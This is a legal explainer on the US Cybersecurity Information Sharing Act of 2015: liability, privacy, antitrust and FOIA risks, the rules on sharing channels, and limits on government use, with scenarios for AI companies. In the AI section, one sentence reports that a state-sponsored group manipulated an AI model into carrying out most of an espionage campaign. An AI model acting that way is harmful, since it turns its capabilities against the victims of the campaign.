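# Legal protections for voluntary cyber threat sharing and their application to AI companies

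## What legal risks does a company take when it shares cyber threat data?

In cyber threat sharing, companies exchange information about attacks on computer systems with each other and with governments, so that what one victim learns can protect others. Companies hold much of the useful information, but sharing it may expose them to lawsuits, investigations or the loss of their own secrets. In the United States, Congress tried to lower those risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which authorizes companies to share certain security data and protects them in several ways when they do. The law will lapse on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again, as Matishak reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

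The abbreviation CISA is confusing because it also refers to a federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and was created in November 2018, almost three years after the law. It operates the main channel through which companies send threat data to the government. It also works with the Department of Justice (DOJ) on official guidance to the law, including DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). Headlines saying that "CISA" has expired refer to the law, and the agency continues to operate even if the law lapses.

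### What companies exchange, and with whom

Most threat data is dry and technical. The basic unit is the indicator, which Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a manual from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe as a technical trace suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. It might be the internet address (IP address) of a server that controls infected machines, or the subject line of a malicious email. It might also be a file hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Identical files give the same hash, so a company that receives the hash of a malicious program can search its own computers for the program without ever handling a copy. (CISA 2015 has its own legal definition of a "cyber threat indicator", built as a list of categories.)

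Other threat data describes how attackers work, including the tools they use, the steps they follow, and the tricks that get an employee to open a file. Companies also share vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, equipment or procedures that an attacker could exploit. DHS and DOJ give some examples. A newspaper whose website is flooded with junk traffic can share the addresses the traffic comes from. A software publisher can share a flaw it has found in its own product. An engineering company that has had an intrusion can describe the types of files the intruders seem to have taken, to warn firms that have similar files.

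Companies share cyber threat data with each other directly or through their sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Federal agencies also send and receive this data. The FBI, for instance, might give banks the addresses of computers that have attacked other banks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that sends threat indicators from machine to machine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the system mainly carries indicators from government agencies, although companies can contribute their own.

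An indicator may pass from a company to an ISAC, then to DHS, and then to other agencies. DHS and DOJ treat each transmission as a separate act of sharing, and each sender has to meet the law's conditions itself.

A cyberattack can do more damage when an organization that knows about it does not warn others. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for financial firms learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The virus later reached an estimated 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

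### The legal risks

No general rule forbids a company from sharing threat data, with or without CISA 2015. When the law lapsed in the autumn of 2025, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised clients that sharing remained permissible but had become riskier, particularly between private companies. The risks come from laws that legislators and courts made for other purposes. The fullest catalogue of these risks is the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, published in March 2015, nine months before the law passed. It cites a survey of more than 700 security practitioners in which half named potential liability as the main reason for not joining a sharing scheme.

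The obvious risk is that customers whose data a company has lost may sue it for negligence. Such a case depends heavily on whether the company could have foreseen the attack, and shared threat data can be evidence that it could. Suppose a retailer tells its ISAC in March that someone has been testing card-stealing software on its tills, and in May thieves take its customers' card numbers. The customers' lawyers can offer the March message as proof that the retailer knew of the threat. A company that only received the warning and did nothing is in a similar position.

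Shareholders can use the same evidence. After the retailer Target disclosed that hackers had stolen the card details of 40 million shoppers, shareholders sued its directors and officers for failing to prevent the breach and for misstating its extent. In such a case, shareholders could use a company's messages to an ISAC to show what the officers knew and when. The Congressional Research Service still thought the added negligence risk was fairly small. Plaintiffs would have to link the later attack to the one in the warning, and courts often dismiss customers' negligence claims because the losses are purely financial or have not happened yet. CISA 2015 also shields companies from some suits over the sharing itself.

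Privacy law poses a more serious risk. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 includes the Wiretap Act, which restricts the interception of messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act, which limits when service providers may disclose users' messages and account records. If a webmail company finds a virus in a customer's email, it can probably tell another company which internet address the email came from, since an address is not the content of a message. To share the email's text, it would need an exception, such as the customer's consent. Another exception lets a provider disclose content to protect its own rights or property, but arguably not to protect someone else's, which is often the purpose of sharing.

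The Stored Communications Act is stricter when the recipient is the government, because it then restricts sharing customer records as well as the content of communications. In 2015, lawyers disagreed over how far that restriction went. DOJ said providers could give agencies the characteristics of a virus, but one commentator reported that many read the ban as covering even malware code and attackers' addresses. At that time, eight states also generally required both parties to a communication to consent to its interception, and one of those parties may be the attacker. Litigation is a realistic risk. The law firm Wiley noted in Wiley Connect's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* that plaintiffs frequently use wiretapping laws to attempt class actions over common online practices. The risk also depends heavily on the kind of company. A manufacturer that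 shares a malicious email sent to its own staff probably has no problem under the Stored Communications Act, because it does not offer email to the public.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damage. If two payment companies hold a weekly call about attacks, trading malware samples is fairly safe. But if they also agree that each will pass the cost of new defenses on to customers, a court may treat that agreement as illegal without weighing its benefits. DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, announced in 2014 that sharing technical threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement could not stop a private party from suing, however, and in 2015 the Congressional Research Service knew of no court decision that directly addressed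 the question. CISA 2015 later added an antitrust exemption.

A company can also lose trade secret protection for the information it shares. Information counts as a trade secret only while its owner makes an effort to keep it secret, and voluntary disclosure to an outsider generally ends the protection. A chemical company that reports a break-in and describes the production process the thieves copied may lose protection for that process. Two companies can deal with this risk in a contract, but agreements with the government were more difficult. Before 2015, companies that wanted access to DHS's threat data had to sign an agreement that reportedly included language giving up some intellectual property rights. A former DHS official said these agreements caused some companies "a lot of heartburn".

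Sharing can also put legal privilege at risk, which lets a company keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court. If a company sends an agency its lawyers' report on a breach, an opponent in a later lawsuit may argue that the company has waived the privilege and must produce the report. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* calls the 2015 law's protection for privilege "critical", but refers only to a "perceived need" for its liability and antitrust protections.

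Shared information may also become public under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records. If a regional bank tells an agency which of its systems attackers got into, a journalist or a rival might request the agency's file on the attack. The agency could often refuse, because FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the bank cannot be sure of that when it decides whether to report the attack. CISA 2015 and an older program for critical infrastructure both offer firmer exemptions, each with conditions.

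The Congressional Research Service wrote that perhaps the main concern about sharing data with the government is that a regulator might use it. Its example is LabMD, a medical laboratory in Georgia. In 2010 a cyber-intelligence company told the government that billing information for nearly 9,000 LabMD patients was accessible on a file-sharing network, and the FTC used the tip to open an investigation. LabMD had not shared anything itself, so the example is imperfect, but it shows how security data given to the government for one purpose can lead to an enforcement case, as companies fear. Publicly traded companies also have to consider the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could compare what a company told an agency about a breach with what it told investors.

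It is disputed how much these risks should worry a company. WilmerHale conceded that the risk "in reality may not be material", and few of these questions have produced much case law. But even a lawsuit the company wins is expensive to defend. The company also bears the risk of sharing while much of the benefit goes to others, so refusing is an easy choice for a cautious legal department. Johnson and colleagues warned that arbitrary restrictions from such departments make shared data less useful and less timely. Industry acts as though the legal protections for sharing matter. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 banks, utilities and others were asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

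### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

Everything so far concerns data a company could have kept to itself. Under the text of CISA 2015 on the government's govinfo site, a non-federal entity "may" share an indicator, but that wording does not require it to.

Other laws do require companies to report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require certain companies to report incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that sharing under CISA 2015 is continual, runs among all participants and may prevent an attack, while a CIRCIA report is occasional, goes one way and describes something that has already happened.

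Voluntarily sharing threat data does not satisfy a legal duty to report an attack, as DHS and DOJ state expressly in their guidance. For example, a pipeline company that sends the hash of a malicious file to its ISAC must still file any report the law requires about the same attack. The table compares these two laws with two others that affect what a company can safely disclose.

| US framework | What it does |
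|---|---|
| CISA 2015 | Authorizes voluntary sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures (steps that detect, prevent or mitigate a threat), and protects companies that meet its conditions |
| Stored Communications Act | Limits when service providers may disclose users' messages and account records |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program | Limits disclosure and use of infrastructure security information that companies voluntarily give the government |
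| CIRCIA | Will require certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the CISA agency |

### What an AI company might share

Government and industry have both begun to bring AI developers into these exchanges. In January 2025 the CISA agency released a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily share information about incidents (Livesay, 2025, *CISA publishes JCDC playbook for artificial intelligence community on cybersecurity info-sharing*). The government followed in July 2026 with a group that brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A month later the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026,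 *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

Like any other firm, an AI company can share malware samples and hostile addresses. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also hold three kinds of data that are more particular to their business:

- Signs of access to model weights. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever copies them can run it. Signs of access might include an unfamiliar login to the servers that store them, or an unusually large transfer out of the company's network.
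- Patterns of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, stronger one. CNAS lists unusual query patterns, coordinated attempts at extraction, and abuse of the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model.
- Records of users who misuse a model, such as what they typed, what the model answered and which accounts they used.

The legal risks depend on whether the data concerns a break-in to steal model weights or distillation. Data about a break-in looks much like data about any other break-in, except that a full account might reveal how a developer guards its most valuable asset. Evidence of distillation is most useful to other developers, who are competitors, so sharing it immediately raises antitrust questions.

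Records of misuse raise the most serious privacy concerns because they can contain people's conversations. They may also be the only evidence of a serious attack. In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign, with people only supervising. CNAS notes that Anthropic caught the campaign through its internal monitoring.

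## When does the 2015 law protect a company from lawsuits?

Section 1503 of CISA 2015 permits companies to do three things even where another law would forbid them. Section 1505 requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over only two of those activities. When a company sends data to the government, this protection also depends on the channel the company uses.

Congress ordered DHS and DOJ to write their guidance within 60 days of the law's passage. The first version came out in February 2016 and the latest in April 2024. The guidance does not have the force of law, so a court could read the statute differently.

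### What the law permits

The three permissions appear in the United States Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. The first lets a private entity monitor its own information systems and any data stored on them or passing through them. The entity may also monitor someone else's system if the owner agrees in writing, as when a hospital hires a security contractor to watch its network.

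The second permission lets a company operate defensive measures, which can be as simple as a firewall rule that blocks a type of malicious traffic. The company may operate them on its own systems to protect its own rights or property, or on another organization's systems with written consent.

The third permission lets any non-federal entity share indicators and defensive measures with, and receive them from, any other non-federal entity or the federal government. It covers companies and state, local and tribal governments. It doesn't cover foreign governments, but DHS and DOJ consider most foreign companies eligible.

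All three permissions require a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the data in it, from a threat or vulnerability. Whether sharing a fact meets this requirement can depend on who shares it and why. For example, a researcher who names a hacked software supplier so that its customers can check their systems has a cybersecurity purpose, but a rival that spreads the name to sell its own product does not.

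The definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to another party's system or data without that party's consent. A bank may block a server that is attacking it, but it may not log in to that server and delete stolen customer records stored there. The U.S. Congress's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* says the law does not authorize "hacking back."

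The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), a report on an earlier version of the bill, acknowledged that a defensive measure on one network can affect others. The committee meant to authorize measures that cause no substantial harm elsewhere, even if they cause lesser harm, foreseen or not. In The Cipher Brief's *Not the Answer*, a critic of the bill objected that courts would have to work out what "substantial" means, and that a defender who misidentifies an attacker could damage a bystander's network. The final definition does not explain "substantial."

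### How it overrides other laws

Each permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". DHS and DOJ read this phrase as overriding any conflicting federal law, civil or criminal. A separate clause, in the United States Code section *Construction and preemption*, overrides any state rule that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an authorized activity. A company that meets the Act's conditions may therefore share an email address as part of an indicator even if a state privacy statute forbids disclosing it.

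The override probably changed most for monitoring. Hennessey (2015), in *The Problems CISA Solves*, described the position before the law passed, drawing on her experience as a lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA). A company that inspected the contents of network traffic needed an exception to the Wiretap Act, and neither of the main ones was reliable:

- **Consent.** A federal court in California let a case against Facebook proceed because users who had agreed to the processing of their messages had not necessarily agreed to scanning for advertising. California's Supreme Court had even applied the state's all-party consent rule to a call that a firm recorded in Georgia.
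- **Self-protection.** Courts read the exception for a provider's own rights or property narrowly, and many companies that need to monitor their networks are not communications providers.

CISA 2015 replaces these tests with one federal permission, but only for monitoring that has a cybersecurity purpose. A company that scans messages for advertising or to check on its staff must still satisfy the older laws.

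Lawyers disagreed about how much monitoring this allows. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, quoted in emptywheel's *Legal Analysis of OmniCISA Reinforces Cause for Concern* (2015), concluded that a network operator may scan data that only passes through its network, even if it is not worried about an attack on its own part of the network. He thought the permission might also cover watching for insiders who try to take data. emptywheel, a blog critical of the law, objected that the wording might allow anything from checking traffic for known attack signatures to reading the content of emails. Jennifer Granick, writing for Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, warned that the clause would interfere with federal regulators' power to make privacy rules for internet providers.

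The law may have changed little for many businesses. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersplaining*, most companies already shared threat data and filtered their traffic without being sued. The legal risk was less clear for internet service providers, which carry other people's communications.

### When a court must dismiss the case

Section 1505, the United States Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), bars any "cause of action" against a private entity for monitoring a system, or for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure, if the entity acted in accordance with the Act. The court must dismiss such a case "promptly", which spares the entity much of the cost of defending it.

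"Private entity" includes companies, nonprofit organizations, most ISACs and a city's water or electricity utility. Other parts of the city government are not private entities, so the law allows them to share information but its lawsuit protection does not cover them.

Section 1505 does not protect companies from lawsuits over operating defensive measures. Suppose a hospital's security contractor blocks a range of internet addresses and accidentally cuts off a clinic that needs the hospital's records. Section 1505 would not protect the contractor if the clinic sued. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said it wanted to keep the existing law on defensive measures because they can have significant effects on networks and in the physical world. The contractor could still argue that section 1503 authorized the block, but it is unclear how far that would defend against an ordinary negligence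 claim. If the contractor sends its blocking rule to another hospital, however, section 1505 does protect it from lawsuits over sending the rule.

To share data "in accordance with" the Act, a company must meet several conditions. The material must fit the legal definition of an indicator or a defensive measure, and the company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose. Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It must also guard the data against unauthorized access and obey any lawful restrictions set by whoever supplied it.

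A company can easily break the first of these conditions by sending too much. DHS and DOJ warn that the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably not qualify, because much of it has nothing to do with the attack. The same applies to network logs sent in bulk. In both cases, the company should extract the indicators and send those instead.

A company that misses a condition loses CISA 2015's protection and faces whatever other laws apply, but it does not commit an offense under the Act, and the Act gives nobody a new right to sue it. The conditions could also slow the "prompt" dismissal. If a plaintiff alleges that a company knew a file contained irrelevant personal details, or that its real aim was to hurt a competitor, a judge may need evidence before deciding whether section 1505 applies. The section does not specify which side has the burden of proof.

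### The channel rule for sharing with the government

A company can use any method to share with another company, but when it shares with a federal agency, section 1505 protects it only if the method is consistent with one paragraph of section 1504 in the United States Code. Under that paragraph, a DHS process is the government's way of receiving indicators sent by email or other electronic media, through a web form, or directly between machines.

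DHS and DOJ describe the channels as they stood in April 2024:

- **Automated Indicator Sharing.** A company signs terms of use and connects its own software to a DHS server, using standard formats for the data. DHS analyzes and cleans each submission, then sends it to all participants, without naming the source unless the source agrees.
- **Web form.** A company fills in a form on the CISA agency's website.
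- **Email.** A company writes to the CISA agency. The message needs no special wording to earn protection.
- **Other DHS programs.** The agency also runs portals for particular groups, such as operators of industrial control systems, and submissions through them count as well.

Most ISACs are private. When a company sends an indicator to a private ISAC, the channel rule does not apply and the company is protected immediately. If the ISAC then passes the indicator to the government, the ISAC must use an approved channel to protect itself. The original company keeps its protection even if the ISAC makes a mistake at that stage.

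The channel rule has two exceptions. Once a company has shared an indicator, it may communicate directly with any federal agency about that indicator to describe the threat or develop a defensive measure. A regulated company may also tell its own federal regulator about a threat, even if it has shared nothing before. For example, a bank can email its banking regulator first. In both cases, section 1505 covers only the indicators and defensive measures in the message, and the other conditions still apply.

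It is unclear whether a telephone call to an agency also qualifies. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in April 2015 that a call, letter or meeting would qualify for lawsuit protection without going through DHS, because these formats carry less privacy risk. The enacted paragraph supports that view, since it names only electronic methods. But DHS and DOJ list only two ways to get the protection outside the DHS process, and a first call to an agency that does not regulate the company is neither. A cautious company would use the web form before calling.

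The rule directs electronic submissions to DHS, a civilian department with privacy procedures, but DHS must automatically pass indicators to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The President may set up a second portal at another agency, but not at the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

### One indicator, three recipients

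Suppose a web-hosting company finds malware on its network that is controlled from a small printing firm's server. Attackers have taken over the server without the firm's knowledge. The hosting company wants to share the server's internet address and the firm's name with a competitor, the CISA agency and the FBI. Other companies may then block the address, and the printing firm may lose business and sue.

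The address and the name can both be indicators because they identify the machine that controls the malware. DHS and DOJ give almost the same example, in which attackers use a small business's equipment to reach other victims. The hosting company wants to stop the attack, so it has a cybersecurity purpose. It deletes a customer's medical details from the log file because they are unrelated to the threat, and it keeps the remaining data secure.

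The hosting company then emails the competitor. If the printer sues over that email, the court must dismiss the case. The antitrust exemption also applies. However, the Act preserves legal privilege and trade secret protection only for data given to the federal government, so the hosting company needs to protect any trade secrets or lawyer's analysis by contract or leave them out of the email. It can also forbid the competitor to pass the data on, and the competitor must obey to keep its own protection.

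Next, the hosting company submits the same data through the CISA agency's web form. The Act again protects the company from the printer's suit. It also provides safeguards for data that the government holds, including an exemption from FOIA.

If the company emails the FBI before it has shared the indicator through DHS, section 1505 does not protect that email, even if the FBI forwards it to DHS immediately. The other protections remain. The company could argue in its defense that section 1503 authorized the email, but section 1505 would not require the court to dismiss the case. If the company submits the web form first and then emails the FBI to describe the same threat, the first exception applies and section 1505 covers the indicators in the email.

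| Protection | Email to a competitor | CISA agency's web form | First report emailed to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that overrides conflicting laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissal of suits over the sharing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| No waiver of privilege or trade secret protection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |
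| Limits on use by regulators | Not relevant | Yes | Yes |

The gap should not discourage a company from reporting a crime. Section 1504 leaves companies free to make otherwise lawful reports to law enforcement, and DHS and DOJ believe such reports generally do not raise liability issues.

### What section 1505 does not cover

Section 1505 bars suits over monitoring and sharing, so it does not stop customers from suing over the breach itself. If thieves take card numbers from a retailer with weak security, the retailer cannot escape a claim about that security by sending the thieves' internet addresses to DHS. Section 1505 also does not keep an earlier warning out of evidence. The PCII program restricts the use of protected information in civil cases, but a company has to meet that program's requirements.

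CISA 2015 gives some protection to a company that receives a warning, because it does not create a duty to pass the warning on or act on it. But Congress explained that the Act leaves duties under other laws unchanged, so customers could still argue that ordinary negligence law required the company to respond.

The law is less clear about whether a company is protected when sharing breaks a contract. Suppose the hosting company had promised the printer never to reveal its customers' names. The United States Code provides that nothing in the Act overrides a contract or terms of service, so the printer could sue for breach of that promise. The hosting company would reply that section 1505 bars any cause of action over protected sharing and makes no exception for contracts. The printer probably has the better argument, because preserving a contract right would mean little if nobody could enforce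 it. A company that expects to share threat data can avoid the dispute by writing permission to share into its contracts.

### Bad faith and gross negligence

The Senate's version of the bill, S. 754, would not have required courts to dismiss a case against a company that had engaged in "gross negligence or willful misconduct". The enacted section 1505 has no such exception. A defendant could argue that Congress considered the exception and dropped it, so even a grossly negligent company is protected if it met the Act's conditions.

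Those conditions still exclude much of what people would call bad faith. A company that reports a rival's server as malicious just to disrupt the rival's business has no cybersecurity purpose, and one that knowingly sends irrelevant personal details has broken the rule on removing them. Both companies would lose the protection even without a specific exception for misconduct.

It is less clear whether the law protects a careless company. Suppose the hosting company misreads its logs and names the wrong printer. It acted for a proper purpose and knew of nothing it should have removed, so it may seem to meet the conditions. But the printer could argue that an innocent server's address was never an indicator, because it does not describe or identify a threat. If a court agreed, section 1505 would not cover honest mistakes, and companies would have reason to hesitate before sharing early, uncertain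 evidence. Parts of the definition of an indicator cover activity that only "appears" malicious, which suggests that Congress expected companies to share some data before they were sure.

No court appears to have applied section 1505 in the ten years since it became law. The only case DHS and DOJ cite in their guidance concerns the legal weight of government guidance. Perhaps few people sue over threat sharing, or perhaps the law deters those who would. Either way, lawyers advising on whether section 1505 covers careless mistakes, telephone calls or broken contracts have to work from the statute's wording and history.

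## What may the government do with the data it receives?

When a company sends an indicator to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other agencies receive it too, and the company has little control over where it goes next. Section 1504(d) of Title 6 of the U.S. Code limits what any of these agencies may do with it. The limits cover only indicators and defensive measures. Anything else in the same email or report has only the protection that other laws provide.

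### Keeping shared data confidential

Giving an indicator to the federal government does not waive any legal privilege that already applied to it, or its status as a trade secret. DHS and DOJ read this rule broadly to cover privileges that courts created, including attorney-client privilege and the protection for work prepared for litigation.

Suppose a retailer's lawyers commission a report on a breach, and the report identifies the server that controlled the malware. The retailer can send the server's address to the CISA agency, and customers who sue over the breach cannot argue that doing so waived the privilege. But the lawyers' opinion of the retailer's legal position is not an indicator, so the retailer should leave it out. This protection does not apply if the retailer sends the same material to an ISAC, so the customers could then argue that it had waived the privilege.

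A company can also designate shared data as its own commercial, financial and proprietary information. The company that originated the data must make the designation or give someone else, such as its ISAC, written permission to make it. The designation does not confine the data to one agency, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected the government to keep sharing designated data for cybersecurity purposes, consistent with the owner's claims. Section 1504 attaches no specific consequences to the designation, so its main value may be to support a claim under another law that protects business secrets.

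The FOIA exemption applies without any designation. Some FOIA exemptions let an agency choose to release a record, but agencies must withhold indicators and defensive measures "without discretion". State, tribal and local public-records laws cannot force their release either. A bank can therefore tell an agency how attackers got into its systems without worrying that a journalist will obtain the description through a records request. If the bank's email also complains about its software supplier, the agency would need a different exemption to withhold the complaint.

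CISA 2015 also treats the data as "voluntarily shared", which helps it qualify for separate protection under the PCII program. A similar exemption covers data that a company gives to a state or local agency, although DHS and DOJ believe the agency may decide whether to use the exemption.

Data exempt from FOIA can still be disclosed in litigation. If prosecutors charge the attacker, criminal procedure may require them to give the indicator to the defense, and the United States Code allows that. FOIA covers only government records, so the exemption does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit.

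The last of these protections concerns ex parte contacts, which are communications with a decision-maker that other interested parties do not see. An agency writing a rule or deciding a dispute may have to avoid such contacts or put them on the public record. Suppose a power company finds an intruder in its control systems while a regulator is drafting security standards for the industry. CISA 2015 lets the company send the regulator the indicators without triggering those procedures, but the exemption would not cover an argument in the same email that the draft standards are too expensive. DHS and DOJ link this exemption to concerns about the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

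### What agencies may use the data for

Federal agencies may receive, keep and use shared data "solely" for the purposes in the table. Several of these purposes need not involve cybersecurity.

| Permitted purpose | Does it go beyond cybersecurity? |
|---|---|
| A cybersecurity purpose | No |
| Identifying a cybersecurity threat, its source, or a security vulnerability | No |
| Responding to, preventing or mitigating a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
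| Dealing with a serious threat to a minor, such as sexual exploitation or physical danger, including by investigating and prosecuting it | Yes |
| Preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting a crime that arises from one of the specific threats of harm above | Yes |
| Doing the same for fraud and identity theft under sections 1028 to 1030 of the federal criminal code | Partly: these sections cover hacking, but also forged identity documents and stolen payment cards |
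| Doing the same for espionage and censorship crimes (chapter 37 of the code) | Yes: the crime need not involve a computer |
| Doing the same for crimes against trade secrets (chapter 90 of the code) | Yes: the crime need not involve a computer |

For example, a cloud company might share a server's address because the server controls malware. If the FBI learns that someone is using the same server to plan a bombing, it may use the address to find them. If an AI company shares the address of a computer that copied its model weights, prosecutors may use the address in a trade secrets case against the thief, and the company would probably welcome that.

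The list does not exempt the company that shared the data. If an indicator shows that the company's own employees hacked a competitor, prosecutors may use it against them. Agencies may not use the data for purposes outside the list, which would normally rule out tax and immigration cases.

The Senate committee's version of the list also covered serious violent felonies, which Congress removed before the bill became law. It also required a threat of death or serious harm to be "imminent", but the enacted law requires it to be "specific", so an agency may act on a detailed plan for an attack that is months away. State and local agencies may use data they receive under the Act for the same purposes. The committee's version would have required them to get the sharing company's consent before using it in a criminal case, but the enacted law does not.

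The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that these uses go far beyond cybersecurity. Agencies must also follow DHS and DOJ's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Final Guidelines* (2023), which govern how they receive, keep, use and pass on indicators.

These limits apply only to data that a company shares under CISA 2015. A company can also report a crime to the FBI without using the Act. The FBI may make any lawful use of such a report, even if it repeats what the company has already shared under the Act.

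### The ban on using shared data to regulate

No federal, state, tribal or local government may use data given to the federal government under the Act to "regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities" of any non-federal entity. They also may not use it to regulate anything a company does to comply with mandatory standards.

The ban protects every company, including those that did not share the data. The FTC's investigation of LabMD, for example, began with another firm's tip. If a firm gave a similar tip under CISA 2015 today, and the tip qualified as an indicator, the company it described could rely on the ban.

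As an exception, a regulator whose authority relates specifically to preventing or mitigating cybersecurity threats may use shared data to inform "the development or implementation" of rules about information systems. For example, if many pipeline companies report attacks through the same type of remote login, a regulator of pipeline cybersecurity could use those reports to write a rule requiring stronger passwords. But it could not use one company's report to fine that company for weak passwords.

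The word "implementation" is somewhat unclear. A regulator might argue that choosing which companies to inspect is part of implementing a rule, and that shared data may guide the choice. The Senate committee's report suggests otherwise, describing the exception as narrow and meant to help regulators understand the threats facing their industries.

A second exception lets agencies use the data under the procedures they adopt to carry out CISA 2015, such as those for handling submissions.

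### If the FTC investigates an AI company

Suppose attackers use a flaw in an AI company's remote-access software to reach a server that stores customers' conversations. The company uses the CISA agency's web form to report the flaw, the attackers' internet address and the types of files they took. Six months later, the FTC investigates the company over the same flaw. It suspects that the company's security was unreasonably weak and that its advertising exaggerated how safe customers' data was.

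The FTC can bring such cases because federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In August 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the hotel company Wyndham that this power extends to poor cybersecurity. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times, which led to more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, and the FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls at critical points in its network. emptywheel's *Under CISA, Would Wyndham Be Able to Pre-Empt FTC Action?* (2015) asked whether a negligent company could block such a case by sharing data as soon as it discovered a hack. Its author, who was writing about the Senate bill, had asked many lawyers and had not received a satisfactory answer.

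Under the enacted law, sharing the data probably would not block the FTC's case against the company. The Act restricts what the FTC may do with the shared data, but it does not excuse the company's weak security.

The FTC should not be able to use the web form submission as evidence that the flaw existed or that the company knew about it. DHS does not automatically send indicators to the FTC, but other agencies may pass them on. The ban on this use still applies if the FTC receives the submission that way.

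The FTC's best counterargument is that the ban protects only "lawful activities", and unreasonably weak security is unlawful. The company has two replies:

- **The ban expressly includes enforcement actions.** An enforcement action always alleges that someone broke the law, so the FTC's reading would leave those words with almost no effect. DHS and DOJ also describe the ban as prohibiting the use of shared data in an enforcement action.
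- **A consumer protection case is not on the list of permitted purposes.** The FTC could respond that forcing a company to fix its security is a cybersecurity purpose, a term that the U.S. Congress meant to cover "a broad range of activities". But a court would probably not let this general permission override the specific ban on regulatory use.

The company seems to have the stronger position on the submission itself. The rulemaking exception is unlikely to help the FTC, because it covers making and implementing rules, and because the FTC's authority here is not specific to cybersecurity. The Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, a study of the FTC's enforcement actions, describes that authority as a consumer protection remit.

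**What the FTC may obtain independently.** The FTC can usually get the same facts from other sources. It can demand the company's server logs, its security team's emails and testimony from its engineers, because CISA 2015 does not affect a company's duty to provide information under other laws. It can also use customer complaints, press reports, breach notices and information from whistleblowers. If the logs show that the company left the flaw open for a year, the FTC may use them even though the company reported the same flaw to the CISA agency.

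It remains unclear whether an agency may use a submission to find other evidence for regulating the company. For example, an FTC lawyer might read the submission, learn which server the attackers reached, and then demand that server's logs. The company would argue that the FTC has used the submission to regulate it. The bill the U.S. Senate passed would have banned only using the data "directly" to regulate. Congress removed that word from the final law, which suggests that indirect use is also banned. The FTC would reply that it obtained the logs through its ordinary powers, which the Act leaves intact.

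A similar question arises if the FTC seeks the company's own copy of the submission, as it might by demanding every message the company sent to any government agency about the breach. The company could argue that the submission is protected no matter who supplies it, while the FTC could argue that the ban applies only to the government's copy. The DHS and DOJ guidance does not address either question.

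Even if the company is right, it may struggle to enforce the ban. The Act requires audits, and penalties for officials who knowingly and willfully misuse the data, but section 1504 does not require courts to exclude the resulting evidence. The company might also never learn what prompted the FTC's demand. It should at least keep a dated copy of everything it submits, so it can later compare the FTC's questions with what it told the CISA agency.

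### Sharing through a channel without lawsuit protection

A company that emails its first report to the FBI does not get section 1505's protection from lawsuits over that email. According to DHS and DOJ, it still keeps all the protections described here: privilege, proprietary status, the FOIA and ex parte exemptions, the limits on use and the ban on regulatory use.

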